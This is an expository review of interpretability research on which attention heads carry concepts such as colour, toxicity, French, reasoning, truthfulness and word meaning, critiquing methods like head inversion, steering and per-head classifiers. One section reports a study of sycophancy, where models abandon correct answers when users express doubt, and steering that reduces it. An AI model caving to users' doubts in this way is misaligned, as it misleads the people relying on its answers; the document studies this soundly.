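The effect on toxicity is much weaker than the effect on colours. Intervening on eight heads removed almost three quarters of the colour words from LLaVA-NeXT-7B's captions, whereas intervening on 32 heads removed between a third and a half of Mistral-7B's toxic responses. This would be expected if an evaluative property involved more heads than a concrete one, but the two experiments differ in almost every other respect. The toxicity list was deliberately incomplete, the prompts encouraged toxic responses, the classifier scored whole responses rather than counting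 words, and only LLaVA-NeXT-7B took images as input. An incomplete list alone is enough to produce the pattern, since it can miss heads that write the words it lacks. SOMP's advantage over the logit lens was also smaller for toxicity than in captioning, and with 8 heads on Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity the logit lens did slightly better on the classifier's count (0.81 against 0.83).

Toxicity has a recognisable vocabulary, but it isn't clear which words to list for truthfulness. A list of "true", "false", "correct" and "wrong" would rank heads by how much they write in the directions of those words, which a model produces mainly when asked for a verdict. A head's output could differ between true and false statements even though the model goes on to produce ordinary words in both cases. Such a head could look just like Head B in the example above and score close to 1%.

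## From "dog" to "reasoning": heads found by similarity to a concept direction

A concept like truthfulness has no obvious word list, so a researcher has to specify it another way. Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2025), in *From Concepts to Components*, use a concept direction and look for heads whose outputs point the same way. They present this method, Scalable Attention Module Discovery, as a way to map arbitrary concepts to heads. They tried it on concepts from "dog" to "reasoning" and concluded that only 3 to 10 heads are crucial for each.

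### Getting a direction and ranking the heads

For simple concepts, Su and colleagues take the direction from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild each of a language model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. People label each direction by the texts that activate it, so a researcher can look up the one labelled "dog".

A difference of means, the average over examples minus the average over non-examples, works without such labels. For concepts such as "reasoning", where non-examples are hard to define, Su and colleagues use only the average over examples. For image classifiers, they use the class label's row in the unembedding matrix.

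They then run the model on n prompts that exemplify the concept. If a(p) is the vector a head adds on prompt p, and v is the concept direction, the head's selection score is

(1/n) Σ cos(a(p), v)

The cosine is the dot product divided by the lengths of both vectors, so it is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The K heads with the highest scores form the concept's "module". To suppress or amplify the concept, the researcher rescales the output of these heads, as Basile and colleagues do.

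This score keeps the sign, unlike that of SOMP, the word-list method, so a head that consistently writes in the direction opposite to "dog" ranks at the bottom. It ignores the length of a head's vectors, as SOMP's score does. A head that writes the "dog" direction into every text also scores as high as one that writes it only into texts that mention a dog.

The image experiment also leaves open whether the model can still detect an object it no longer labels correctly. Su and colleagues chose three heads for each label in a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. Inverting the heads' signs reduced accuracy on the chosen label to 0% and left most other labels intact, though accuracy fell on some similar ones. The model's score for "tabby cat" is the dot product of that label's row with the final vector. Heads that point along the row raise this score directly,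 so inverting them lowers it almost by definition, even if the model still detects the cat.

### "Dog", "San Francisco", "yelling" and "French"

Su and colleagues studied the simple concepts in Gemma-2-2B-it, a small language model with 208 attention heads (26 layers of 8). From a published set of labelled autoencoder directions, they picked a noun ("dog"), a name ("San Francisco"), a verb ("yelling") and a language ("French"). They left out abstract concepts such as "bravery" and "humor" because these are hard to evaluate even qualitatively. For each concept, they collected about 100 prompts that strongly activated the direction and chose the top five heads.

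With the "dog" heads inverted, the model named the hummingbird as the best-known animal that barks. With the "yelling" heads inverted, it responded to an invitation to yell by recommending a more constructive approach. Inverting the "San Francisco" heads had a broader effect. When asked for five cities in California, the model listed New York City, London and Chicago before Los Angeles. Su and colleagues suspect that the autoencoder's direction covers more than San Francisco. The heads themselves might also have several functions, and single examples can't distinguish these explanations.

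Amplifying the heads by a factor of 10,000 tended to make the model repeat the concept. Some of the amplified answers were still readable, probably because Gemma 2 models rescale each attention layer's total output before adding it to the residual stream. In most transformers, the output of heads amplified that much would be far larger than everything else in the stream.

Only "French" has a quantitative test. Su and colleagues asked the model 3,188 questions in French and inverted its five "French" heads, which reduced the share of answers in French from 85.35% to 1.66%. They then steered the model with the autoencoder's direction itself, without selecting any heads. After a long search for the best strength, this left 3.98% of the answers in French. Inverting the heads worked slightly better and needed no search.

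This is a large effect on many questions, and it shows that five heads are enough to switch the language of the reply, at least under sign inversion. It doesn't show that they hold the model's knowledge of French, because Su and colleagues counted the language of the answers but did not report how many were correct. If the model answered most questions correctly in English, it must still have understood them. All five heads are in the later layers. Su and colleagues connect this with earlier findings that multilingual models work in something like English internally and translate near the end. On that account, these heads would control the translation.

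The "French" heads may not be specific to French either. PaperNotes' *From Concepts to Components*, an unsigned summary of the version published at ICLR 2026, reports that French and Spanish led to the same heads. Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Focusing on Language*, found both language-specific and language-general heads in three other multilingual models. "Heads for answering in a language other than English" might therefore be a better label. Inverting the "French" heads on Spanish questions could test this.

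Su and colleagues report no control with random heads. Basile and colleagues compared their chosen heads with random ones from the same layers, and the same comparison here would show whether any five late heads could disrupt the choice of language. I would be surprised if they could, given how cleanly the model switched to English. The control matters more for the other three concepts, because the evidence for them is only a few sample answers.

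### A gain of 11 questions on GSM8K

Su and colleagues describe reasoning as a more abstract concept. It is less concrete than "dog", but it also differs in being something the model does rather than something a text is about.

To find the direction, they averaged the model's activations on the first 100 test questions, without answers, from GSM8K, a collection of school maths word problems. They then amplified the top five heads by a factor of 1.4 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 1.2 in Gemma-7B. They chose both factors by trying several values. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

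| Benchmark | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths) | +0.83 (84.61 to 85.44) | +2.35 (54.36 to 56.71) |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | −0.08 | +0.41 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | +0.6 | 0.0 |
| MBPP+ (programming) | −1.8 | +1.0 |

The abstract gives the gain on GSM8K as 1.6%, which is the average of the two models' gains in points. Neither model gained 1.6 points, and their relative gains were 1.0% and 4.3%.

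GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so Llama got 11 more right and Gemma 31 more. By the usual test for paired results, Llama's net gain is significant at the 5% level only if no more than about 31 answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. For Gemma, the limit is about 250. Su and colleagues do not report how many answers changed, so neither result is certain, though Gemma's looks more solid.

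Trying several factors makes a chance gain more likely if the search used the test questions. Suppose amplification had no benefit and each factor changed 60 answers at random. The net change would have a standard deviation of √60, or about 7.7 questions. The best of five independent factors would then gain about 9 questions on average, close to Llama's 11.

Su and colleagues offer the other benchmarks as evidence that the intervention does little damage elsewhere. Llama lost only 0.07 points on MT-bench, which rates conversation from 1 to 10. But limited damage elsewhere doesn't establish whether the five heads carry reasoning. Programming also takes reasoning, yet Llama's loss on MBPP+ was larger than its gain on GSM8K. PaperNotes reports a rise from 39.78 to 40.58 on MATH, a harder set of maths problems, which suggests some transfer within mathematics.

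Even a reliable gain would be weak evidence that the five heads carry reasoning. Heads that keep the model's attention on the numbers in a problem, or make it write out more steps, could raise the score without doing the reasoning. Inverting the five heads would have been more informative, especially if compared with inverting random heads from the same layers. If the five heads carry reasoning, inverting them should sharply reduce accuracy on GSM8K while the model still writes fluent text and answers simple factual questions.

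### What an average over maths prompts contains

The direction also may not stand for reasoning, because an average over maths prompts keeps everything those prompts have in common, including their topic, their format and the fact that they are in English. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026), which tests ways of describing activations in words, averages over whole passages precisely because this retains whatever is present throughout.

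Suppose the average stream over all kinds of prompts is a vector of length 10, and maths problems add a perpendicular part of length 2. The average over maths prompts has length √(10² + 2²), or about 10.2. A head that writes only the maths part has a cosine of 2/10.2 = 0.20 with this average, while a head that writes only the general part has a cosine of 10/10.2 = 0.98. The method would choose the second head for "reasoning", although it does the same thing on every prompt.

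Subtracting the average over other prompts would remove the general part and reverse the ranking. But it wouldn't remove the topic, so the result might still be a direction for arithmetic or for word problems. A better contrast set would contain word problems about the same things, in the same format, that state the answer outright. Subtracting their average would leave a direction that has more to do with working the answer out.

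The choice of layer also affects which heads are found. Su and colleagues note that researchers typically take such a direction from the last token in the final layer. The residual stream there is about to be converted into scores for the next token, so its average over maths prompts depends heavily on how the answers begin. Late heads that help choose the opening words can align directly with this direction. An early head might compute which quantities belong together and write the result in a form that later layers transform. Its cosine with the final direction could be close to zero even if the answer depends on that head, as with the two heads in the red-and-blue example.

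In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) used a different method, grouping autoencoder features that activate together into components. Most of the components for concepts such as countries came from the first layer, while those for relations such as "capital city" were concentrated in later layers. These components are not heads, so this doesn't contradict the result for heads, but together the two results show that the layer in which a concept seems to sit depends on the method used to find it.

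### Whether 3 to 10 heads are enough for every concept

The method returns exactly as many heads as the researcher asks for. Su and colleagues set this number, K, to 3 for image labels, to 5 for the four simple concepts and "reasoning", and to 10 in one further experiment, which is where the range "3 to 10" comes from. "Dog" and "reasoning" appear equally localised because both got five heads, and the same would be true at K = 50. Five heads make up 2.4% of the heads in Gemma-2-2B-it but only 0.5% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

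*Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) also ranks heads by a concept score. It describes its scores as continuous rankings over all the heads, so a top-k set is just the first k, and says that the scores do not prove causal use.

Su and colleagues justify their choices of K by plotting the scores in descending order, which showed a sharp separation between the top five and the rest for all four simple concepts. For the experiments as a whole, they claim only that their values of K "usually" select the most significant heads.

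Sorted data often drops steeply at the top, though. If the highest scores follow an exponential distribution, the expected gap between the kth score and the next is proportional to 1/k. Taking the expected gap between first and second place as one unit, the score falls on average by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 = 2.28 units from first place to sixth, but by only 0.65 units from sixth to eleventh. A few heads would stand out in the plot even if all the scores came from the same distribution. Interpreting the drop therefore requires a baseline, such as the same plot for random directions.

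*The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) uses a baseline of this kind. It compares heads with 5,000 random directions that have the same statistical structure as the model's activations, and corrects for searching over many heads. It found a median of six aligned heads per concept and at most nine. This lends some independent support to the range proposed by Su and colleagues, since the number came from a statistical test. But the test appears to consider only the best head at each depth, which would limit the count. It also measures a head's alignment with a concept, not how much the output depends on that head.

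Su and colleagues concede much of this, stating that their method does not establish causality, that a module may contain too many or too few heads, and that they have not analysed how stable the selection is. They found, however, that 19 of the 20 heads for the simple concepts stayed the same when they used the base model from which Gemma-2-2B-it was trained. This suggests the ranking is reproducible, but it has no bearing on whether five is the right number of heads.

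Inverting five heads removed nearly all the French answers, which is evidence that "French" depends on only a few heads. Perhaps inverting two would have been enough. There is no comparable result for "reasoning". Amplifying five heads gave a slight improvement, which is compatible with reasoning that depends on five heads or on five hundred. Comparing the two concepts would require inverting more and more heads for each in the same model and recording how quickly the behaviour disappears.

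## Countries, emotions, style and truthfulness: classifiers on single heads

With labelled examples, a researcher can train a classifier on a head's own output instead of scoring the head with word lists or autoencoder directions, which come from outside it. This works for any concept people can label, including truthfulness, and it tests whether each head's output is linearly separable by that concept.

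### Training a classifier on one head

The researcher runs the model on labelled texts and records the vector x that one head produces, usually at the last token. Logistic regression then looks for weights θ that bring

1 / (1 + e^(−θ·x))

close to 1 for examples of the concept and close to 0 for non-examples. The researcher trains on most of the texts and uses the accuracy on the rest as the head's selection score. A model with 1,024 heads needs 1,024 small classifiers.

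High held-out accuracy shows that the concept is linearly separable in this head's output for this dataset, but not that the model uses it. Suppose one head in layer 5 of a 32-layer model writes a vector u whenever a text is about Europe. Any later head that attends to that position receives u as part of its input, and its output will usually contain some trace of u. With 32 heads per layer, up to 864 later heads could carry the trace, and a classifier might succeed on hundreds of them. Removing the layer-5 head would erase the trace from all of them, while removing one of the later heads might change nothing.

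Low accuracy isn't proof of irrelevance either, as the two heads in the red-and-blue example illustrate.

### Eight tasks, from animals to cartoon characters

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, tested single heads on eight classification tasks. Their prompts imply a class without naming it, such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower" for France. The simplest version of their method needs no training:

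1. Run the model on each class name and record the head's output.
2. Subtract the average over all the class names, which removes what they share, such as being a country. Scale each result to length 1 to get a class direction.
3. Run the model on a prompt, take the dot product of the head's output with each class direction, and choose the class with the largest result.

A second version also trains a matrix to push the class names further apart, still without labelled prompts. A third uses sparse autoencoders and gives broadly similar results.

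The table shows the accuracy of the best head in LLaMA3-8B. The "gain over chance" column gives the share of the distance from chance to 100% that the untrained version covered. The last column shows how often the model itself gave the right class name the highest score. All figures are percentages.

| Task | Chance | Best head, no training | Gain over chance | Best head, trained on names | Model's own answer |
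|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Languages | 17 | 89.1 | 87 | 87.8 | 94.0 |
| Animals | 17 | 84.2 | 81 | 94.3 | 99.7 |
| Countries | 20 | 83.0 | 79 | 79.6 | 79.5 |
| Companies | 25 | 80.3 | 74 | 81.3 | 88.5 |
| Authors of literary quotes | 17 | 63.0 | 56 | 75.1 | 68.8 |
| Fruits | 25 | 59.4 | 46 | 73.6 | 49.0 |
| Cartoon characters' phrases | 17 | 54.5 | 45 | 61.3 | 42.0 |
| Emotional sentences | 17 | 52.4 | 43 | 53.5 | 68.4 |

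Picking the best of 1,024 heads inflates these numbers somewhat. If every head's predictions were independent random guesses on 300 prompts with six classes, the best head would still score about 24%, but all the results in the table are well above that. In the much smaller GPT-2, the best head reached only 17.4% on emotions without training, though it reached 88.1% on languages.

Animals and countries were clearly easier to classify than emotions and cartoon style. Ambiguous names are a likelier reason than concreteness, since fruits are as concrete as animals but scored about the same as emotions without training. "Apple" is also a company and "Orange" a colour, so these words give poor directions for the fruits.

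The same problem could affect emotions. A low score may only mean that the word "shame" produces a different vector from a sentence about someone who is ashamed. A classifier trained on the sentences might still separate shame from fear, but Saurez and colleagues left such classifiers out because they tended to overfit. The reported accuracies therefore depend on both how separable the classes are and how well a single word captures each one.

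The country task may have required matching countries to continents rather than landmarks to countries. The appendix describes the dataset as all countries grouped by continent, and the five classes of 39 prompts total 195, the usual count of the world's countries. The appendix also lists seven authors and seven emotions, while the main text has six of each, so the chance levels are approximate.

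The results don't show whether countries and animals are concentrated in fewer heads. Saurez and colleagues give exact accuracies only for the best head. They show other heads in charts but don't count how many succeed or in which layers. The closest they come to a count is the share of LLaMA3-8B's heads in which class names were, on average, more similar to their own prompts than to those of other classes. This share was 97.6% for animals, 91.5% for countries, 89.6% for emotions and 86.0% for cartoon characters.

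A head with no relevant information would pass this test about half the time, and any margin counts as a pass. Still, the figures suggest that most heads carry at least a little information about each of these concepts. The gap between countries and emotions is two percentage points. Saurez and colleagues did not alter any heads, so their results do not show how many of them affect the model's answers.

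In some cases the best head did better than the model. In Mistral-7B, one head identified 81.4% of the countries, while the model itself chose the right name only 33.9% of the time. The model may contain information that it doesn't use. The gap could also be an artefact of scoring, because each name's score was the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, which puts names with many tokens at a disadvantage.

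### An argument for linear structure, and what it assumes

Saurez and colleagues also argue that the architecture of transformers forces concepts into a linear form. They assume that every layer adds to the residual stream, that the same weights apply at every position, and that the unembedding matrix and the matrices heads use to move information are linear. If h is the model's activation, they consider features for which some vector w gives the same w·h in all contexts with the same feature value. The activations in two such contexts can differ only in directions perpendicular to w. Information about the feature must therefore lie in a subspace that doesn't depend on the context.

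The proof is short because it assumes linear decodability. It doesn't establish which concepts are linearly decodable, and "the two objects have the same colour" is not linearly decodable from the outputs of the two colour heads. MLPs and attention patterns also process the stream nonlinearly, and the researchers acknowledge that features used to set attention patterns may not have the same structure.

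An experiment on a two-layer transformer that learned division modulo 97 supports the idea that a linear output layer encourages linear representations. With an MLP in place of its linear output layer, the model got about 95% of the validation problems right, but a linear probe on the same activations got only about 20%. However, linear structure still emerged in some training runs, and the model was small and its task narrow.

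The claim that a class name supplies the right direction needs a further assumption. Let w = (1, 1), and let h be the vector a prompt produces. Suppose "France" produces (1, 0), "the country of the Eiffel Tower" produces (0, 1), and every other prompt produces (0, 0). Then w·h is 1 for both French prompts and 0 for the rest, so the feature is perfectly decodable. But the two French vectors are perpendicular, so the vector for "France" can't be used to recognise the description. The proof excludes such cases by assuming that a name's vector contains little apart from the feature's own direction. That assumption seems roughly true for animals but may be false for emotions.

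### Inference-Time Intervention

Truthfulness has no class name that would work in this way, but labelled examples exist. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier on every head of LLaMA-7B, an early open model. They made 5,918 examples by pairing each of the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, which invite common misconceptions, with true and false answers.

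A classifier on the best head's output reached 83.3% accuracy at telling true answers from false ones on held-out question-answer pairs. Many other heads were close to chance. A single classifier on the outputs of all the heads together reached 84.4%, so the other heads added little. The proper baseline is about 56%, the score from always guessing "false", because the dataset has more false answers than true ones. The pairs were split at random, so the training set could contain other answers to the test questions, which may have made the test easier.

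They then tried to make the model more truthful. For each of the top K heads, they subtracted the head's mean activation on false answers from its mean on true answers. While the model wrote an answer, they added the resulting direction to the head's output at every token, scaled by the spread of the head's activations and by a strength α. They settled on 48 heads, just under 5% of the total, and α = 15.

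The main measure multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so that a model can't score well by always declining to comment. With 5% of the questions used to find the directions, the intervention raised LLaMA-7B's score from 30.5% to 43.5%. With half the questions, it raised the score of Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions, from 32.5% to 65.1%. Putting example questions and answers in the prompt instead gave LLaMA-7B a higher score than the intervention did, 49.5%.

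The choice of heads and directions seemed to matter in two comparisons. With random directions, LLaMA-7B scored 31.2%, almost the same as without intervention. Intervening on all the heads gave 35.4%, compared with 42.3% for the selected heads under the same test procedure. The intervention also improved results on other datasets without adjustment. On Natural Questions, which contains real search queries, the model preferred the true answer to a plausible false one 51.3% of the time, up from 46.6%. Accuracy on the MMLU exam questions rose from 35.7% to 40.2%.

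Yet the heads only determine which vectors to add, and their own computations continue as before. The intervention adds the same vectors regardless of the text, and Li and colleagues point out that one could build them into the model as a constant for each layer. Adding a constant doesn't test whether the model needs these heads to answer truthfully, but ablating them would.

### Random heads can work just as well

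Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, repeated the experiment on Alpaca-7B with the 16 heads that had the most accurate classifiers, and compared them with 16 random sets of 16 heads. When they computed the directions as Li and colleagues did, the selected heads did much better than the random sets, many of which had no noticeable effect.

Wang and Veitch then replaced the computed directions with trained ones. They optimised a small edit at the chosen heads to make truthful answers more likely and untruthful ones less likely. Training the edit at the selected heads worked about as well as training it at all the heads, but so did training it at many of the random sets. They also trained edits at 24 random single heads. Five of these edits were as effective as the larger ones, and none of those five heads had an accurate classifier.

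The original advantage of the selected heads therefore came at least partly from the directions. Where a head's output hardly differs between true and false answers, the difference of averages is mostly noise, and adding it doesn't help. A trained direction doesn't have this problem. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) had reported something similar for facts. Editing any layer of the model GPT-J except the last could insert a false fact with a score above 96%, although earlier methods had traced facts to particular layers.

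Each edit in the retest added a vector through the chosen heads, scaled by a number that depended on the outputs of all the heads in the layer. An edit at a head without information about truth could therefore use information from other heads in the same layer. This doesn't make the original claim right, since the vector still worked when added through random heads. But it means the experiment tested where one can add a correction, not where the model gets its information about truth.

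The result also undermines some interventions on heads more than others. A trained edit can insert something the head never wrote, whereas sign inversion only reverses what is already there. Basile and colleagues' country-name heads differed from random ones under inversion, a difference that a trained edit might not have revealed.

### Decoding nearly everywhere, steering in a few heads

Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) compared decoding and steering within the same models in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*. They studied conversations in which a model answers correctly, then switches to a wrong answer because the user expresses doubt. They trained classifiers to distinguish these conversations from ones in which the model kept its answer.

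In Gemma-3-4B, a classifier on the residual stream reached 99.6% accuracy at layer 15, and one on MLP outputs reached 97.3% around layer 10. Classifiers on single heads were accurate for only a few heads, mostly in the middle layers. The researchers then added or subtracted the directions the classifiers had found, and measured how often correct answers became wrong.

| Intervention | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
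|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |
| MLP | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Selected heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Random directions in heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |

In both models, steering the residual stream or the MLPs worked at most two points better than steering along the best random direction, even though the classifiers were accurate. Steering the heads worked best, but the size of the benefit is uncertain for Gemma. The percentages fit a test set of 164 questions. If that was its size, the change for Gemma was from 35 wrong reversals out of 86 to 31 out of 90. For Llama it was from 44 out of 85 to 21 out of 84, which is hard to explain by chance.

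This is the clearest evidence in these studies that a property can be easy to decode at a place where it is hard to change. A classifier on the residual stream can succeed whenever any earlier component has written the relevant information, even if that information has already had its effect. The number of places where decoding works is therefore a poor guide to how many components produce the behaviour. In the Europe example, decoding could work in several hundred places while only one component produces the behaviour.

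It remains unclear whether sycophancy depends on those few heads in particular. Genadi and colleagues tested random directions but report no test of trained directions in randomly chosen heads, the comparison that changed the conclusion about truthfulness. They also didn't remove the selected heads to see whether the reversals stopped.

About a third of their top 32 heads, or roughly ten, were also among the top 32 truthfulness heads found by Li and colleagues' method. Gemma-3-4B has 272 heads, so two random sets of 32 would share about four. Within the heads, the two directions tended to point slightly away from each other, with an average cosine of −0.22. Steering along the truthfulness direction made answers more accurate but hardly changed how often the model gave in when a user doubted it. Avoiding misconceptions and resisting a doubtful user thus seem partly separate, although people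 might call both truthfulness.

### Whether "truthfulness" is one concept across datasets

If different datasets lead to different truth directions, the heads found with one dataset may not be truthfulness heads in general. Most of the evidence on this comes from classifiers on the residual stream.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained classifiers to separate true from false statements using plain factual statements, then tested them on negated ones. On the plain statements, the classifiers were nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards. On the negated statements, classifiers from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, which means they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. This problem disappeared in the middle layers.

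A classifier would fail in this way if it detected whether the words belong together. "Paris" and "France" belong together in both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", but only the first is true. Truth depends on both whether the words match and whether "not" is present, much as "same colour" depends on two colours. The problem may disappear in the middle layers because the model has combined the match and the negation by then.

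Wording alone can cause the same error. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained classifiers only on word patterns, using statements that one number is larger than another. They had 0% accuracy when tested on statements that one number is smaller. A published classifier on Llama-2-13B's activations got 7% on the same transfer, so it may have learned little more than the wording. The equivalent classifier for the larger Llama-2-70B got 55%.

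Transfer between question-answering tasks is also patchy. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) used a model's hidden states to predict whether its answers were correct on seven datasets. Classifiers for three sets of factual questions worked reasonably well on one another's data, but those for biology and mathematics did not transfer. Most pairs of classifier directions had a cosine below 0.5, which the researchers call near-orthogonal. That term is too strong, because two random directions in the 3,584 dimensions of their main model rarely have a cosine above 0.04, so 0.4 would be a considerable resemblance.

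A single direction can work across domains even when classifiers trained on one domain transfer poorly to others. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that classifiers on Llama-3.3-70B transferred well among five kinds of truth, but one trained on lies told where the situation reverses the usual expectation had an AUROC of about 0.28 on those five. A classifier trained on all the domains together did well on every one. Many directions can separate the examples in a narrow dataset, and training on that dataset alone doesn't favour the one that works elsewhere. Azizian and colleagues similarly found that classifiers trained on all seven tasks did almost as well as those trained on each task separately, but did substantially worse when the target task was left out of training.

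The most direct evidence on heads comes from *The Truth Stays in the Family* (Choi, Choi and colleagues, 2026), which scored heads by how well a classifier could distinguish answers that fit a given passage or image from answers that don't. This measures faithfulness to a source, which may itself be wrong. Scores for the language model Vicuna-7B and for two vision-language models built on it had correlations of 0.51 to 0.64, even with different datasets. A ranking of heads from one dataset therefore partly carries over to another, although some heads may simply be easy to decode anything from.

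The correlation between Vicuna-7B and the unrelated Mistral-7B was only 0.04 to 0.08. Choi and colleagues conclude that truthful heads are specific to a model family. But heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily, so there is no reason to expect head 5 in one model to correspond to head 5 in a separately trained one. Truthfulness could be equally concentrated in a few heads in both models, and they would still show almost no correlation.

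The scores may not belong to single heads. Li and colleagues recorded each head's output before the layer's output matrix, but Choi and colleagues' appendix describes recording the activations after that matrix and then cutting the result into as many pieces as there are heads. The layer has by then added all the heads' contributions together, so each piece contains something from every head. If the code follows this description, the correlations show that information about faithfulness stays in the same coordinates when a model is trained further, but they don't show how many heads put it there.

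## Meaning independent of wording and language: heads that copy concepts

Several truthfulness classifiers in the previous section failed because they depended on the wording of a statement. A representation that stays the same when the wording changes would be abstract in a modest sense. This sense differs from the four set out earlier because the concept itself can be concrete, such as a window or a circle. It requires only that "circle", "cercle" and "Kreis" produce much the same vector. Experiments on text and images have found small groups of heads that carry such vectors.

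### Two ways to copy a word

Language models often repeat earlier text, and token induction heads copy it one token at a time. Suppose "waxwing" is split into the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". When "w" appears again, the head attends to the token that followed it the first time, "ax", and raises the score of "ax" as the next token. This works for any string, including nonsense. It is less suited to translation, because a word and its translation often have different numbers of tokens, as with *pommes de terre* and "potatoes".

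Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, argue that models also have concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of a whole word at once. To find them, they used prompts that repeat a sequence of random tokens. In their example, the sequence ends in "bar" and is followed by "waxwing". After a line break, the sequence repeats, and the prompt ends with "w". In a corrupted version, other random tokens replace the first half, so "waxwing" never occurs. The researchers copied one head's output at the second "bar" from the intact run into the corrupted one and measured how much this raised the probability of "ax" after "w".

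The token after "bar" is "w". A head that copies single tokens would bring over only "w", which the prompt already contains, so a head that makes "ax" more likely must have copied more. The head's concept copying score is the average rise in likelihood over 1,024 names and other terms. For the token copying score, the researchers replaced the word with random tokens and measured the rise in likelihood of the next token.

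In Llama-2-7b, which has 1,024 heads, the top concept head scored 0.0011, about ten times the second-highest score. Even this head raised the probability by only about a tenth of a percentage point, so the score is useful for ranking heads but is weak evidence of how much copying depends on them.

A head could also make "ax" more likely by copying several tokens in a row, whatever they are. Feucht and colleagues checked this by using random strings in place of words. In all four models they tested, the largest effect on the second random token was at most a third of the largest effect for real terms. The attention patterns also fit their account. When Llama-2-7b was about to copy "windowpane", the token heads attended to its first token, "window", and the concept heads to its last, "ane". Across all heads, though, the correlation between concept copying score and attention to the ends of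 words was only 0.44.

### What the model loses without each set

Feucht and colleagues then gave the models a numbered list of ten words, followed by a second list with the first nine answers, and had them supply the tenth. Depending on the task, the answers were English translations, synonyms, antonyms, capitalised versions or exact copies. Another task used meaningless strings of tokens. The researchers mean-ablated the top heads on each ranking, replacing each head's output with its average over ordinary text.

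In Llama-2-7b, ablating the concept heads reduced accuracy on translation, synonyms and antonyms but left nonsense copying intact. Ablating the token heads did the reverse. Exact copying of English words survived either ablation, presumably because either set of heads is enough for it, so testing only this task would not have revealed the role of either set.

With 32 token heads ablated, about 3% of its attention heads, Llama-2-7b paraphrased sentences it would otherwise have copied exactly. It kept "comments" and "fiery orb" but dropped "not without pleasure" and changed the word order. In the best result on code, Llama-3-8b rewrote a short Python loop as an equivalent single line. The other three models' versions of the code were not equivalent to the original.

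The division between concept heads and token heads was less clear in other models. Ablating concept heads in OLMo-2-7b also damaged nonsense copying, and ablating token heads in Pythia-6.9b also damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of copying may not have fully separated in Pythia, which was trained on far less text than the other models. Even in Llama-2-7b, ablating concept heads did less harm when the French words were single tokens, possibly because token heads can help with translation in that case.

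### Moving a word without its language

The loss of translation doesn't prove that the concept heads' output is independent of language, so Feucht and colleagues tested this by running Llama-2-7b on two translation prompts. For example, one asked for the Italian translation of a Spanish word, and the other for the Chinese translation of a Japanese word with a different meaning. They copied the concept heads' outputs at the last token from the first run into the second. When the first prompt asked for a translation of the word for "child", the model answered the second with the Chinese word for "child", so the copying changed the answer's meaning but not its language.

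The transfer was strongest with about 80 heads, or 8% of the total. Fewer heads also work, but 80 is still a good deal more than you would expect from the top head's score.

The researchers also copied the outputs of function-vector heads, which help the model carry out a task defined by examples. Copying them from a French–English prompt into a German–Russian one changed the output language to English but kept the word. Copying them from a Spanish–Italian prompt into a Japanese–Chinese one did not change the language. Patching the concept heads worked worst for the languages where patching the function-vector heads worked best. In each of the two Llama models, the top-ranked concept head is also the top-ranked function-vector head. The text experiments therefore support only a partial separation of word and language.

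Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Heads*, found a similar separation for whole sentences. They gave models five example translations and made two corrupted versions. One replaced each translation with a correct one in another language, and the other replaced it with an unrelated sentence in the right language. They then patched in each head's average output from intact prompts to see which heads restored the right answer. Across 20 translation directions, only 5 to 10 heads stood out, fewer than 1% of the total.

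The heads that restored the language were mostly different from those that restored the meaning. In Gemma-3-12B, the top 5% of heads in each ranking had a Jaccard similarity of 0.13, which means they shared about 23% of their heads. Two random sets of that size would share 5% on average.

### Circle, cercle, Kreis

The most precise figures come from a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, which has 1,152 attention heads. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) first showed the model a strip of four panels, each with a letter inside a shape, and asked, for instance, for the letter inside the star. They then copied in each head's query, the vector that determines what the head attends to, from a run in which the answer was in a different panel. They ranked the heads by how far this moved the answer to the letter in that panel, and called the top 32 "gaze heads".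 Copying all 32 queries together moved the answer in 74.0% of cases.

Gandikota and colleagues chose these heads using English questions and single letters, so the selection did not favour heads that are independent of language. They then used the same heads on a new task. Each panel held a coloured shape, and the model had to name the shape of a given colour in English, German, French or Chinese. Without any intervention, the model always answered correctly.

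Suppose the model gets a German question about a star, and the researchers patch in attention head outputs from a run with a French question about a circle. If the patch has no effect, the model answers "Stern". If the patch copies the French word, it answers "cercle". If the patch transfers only the shape, it answers "Kreis", and if it transfers only the language, "étoile". Neither run would produce "Kreis" or "étoile" on its own, so these answers can't come from simply copying the French run's answer.

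Patching the 32 gaze heads moved only the shape in 82.0% of cases, left the answer unchanged in 13.8%, and never changed the language. The researchers then found 16 heads that move only the language. Patching these changed the language in 95.3% of cases and never copied the shape. Patching random heads from the same layers had almost no effect in either experiment. The researchers ranked the heads on one set of images and tested them on another. The table also gives results for a second task, which uses drawings of 16 kinds of object instead of shapes.

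| Task | Heads patched | Only the shape or object changes | Only the language changes |
|---|---|---|---|
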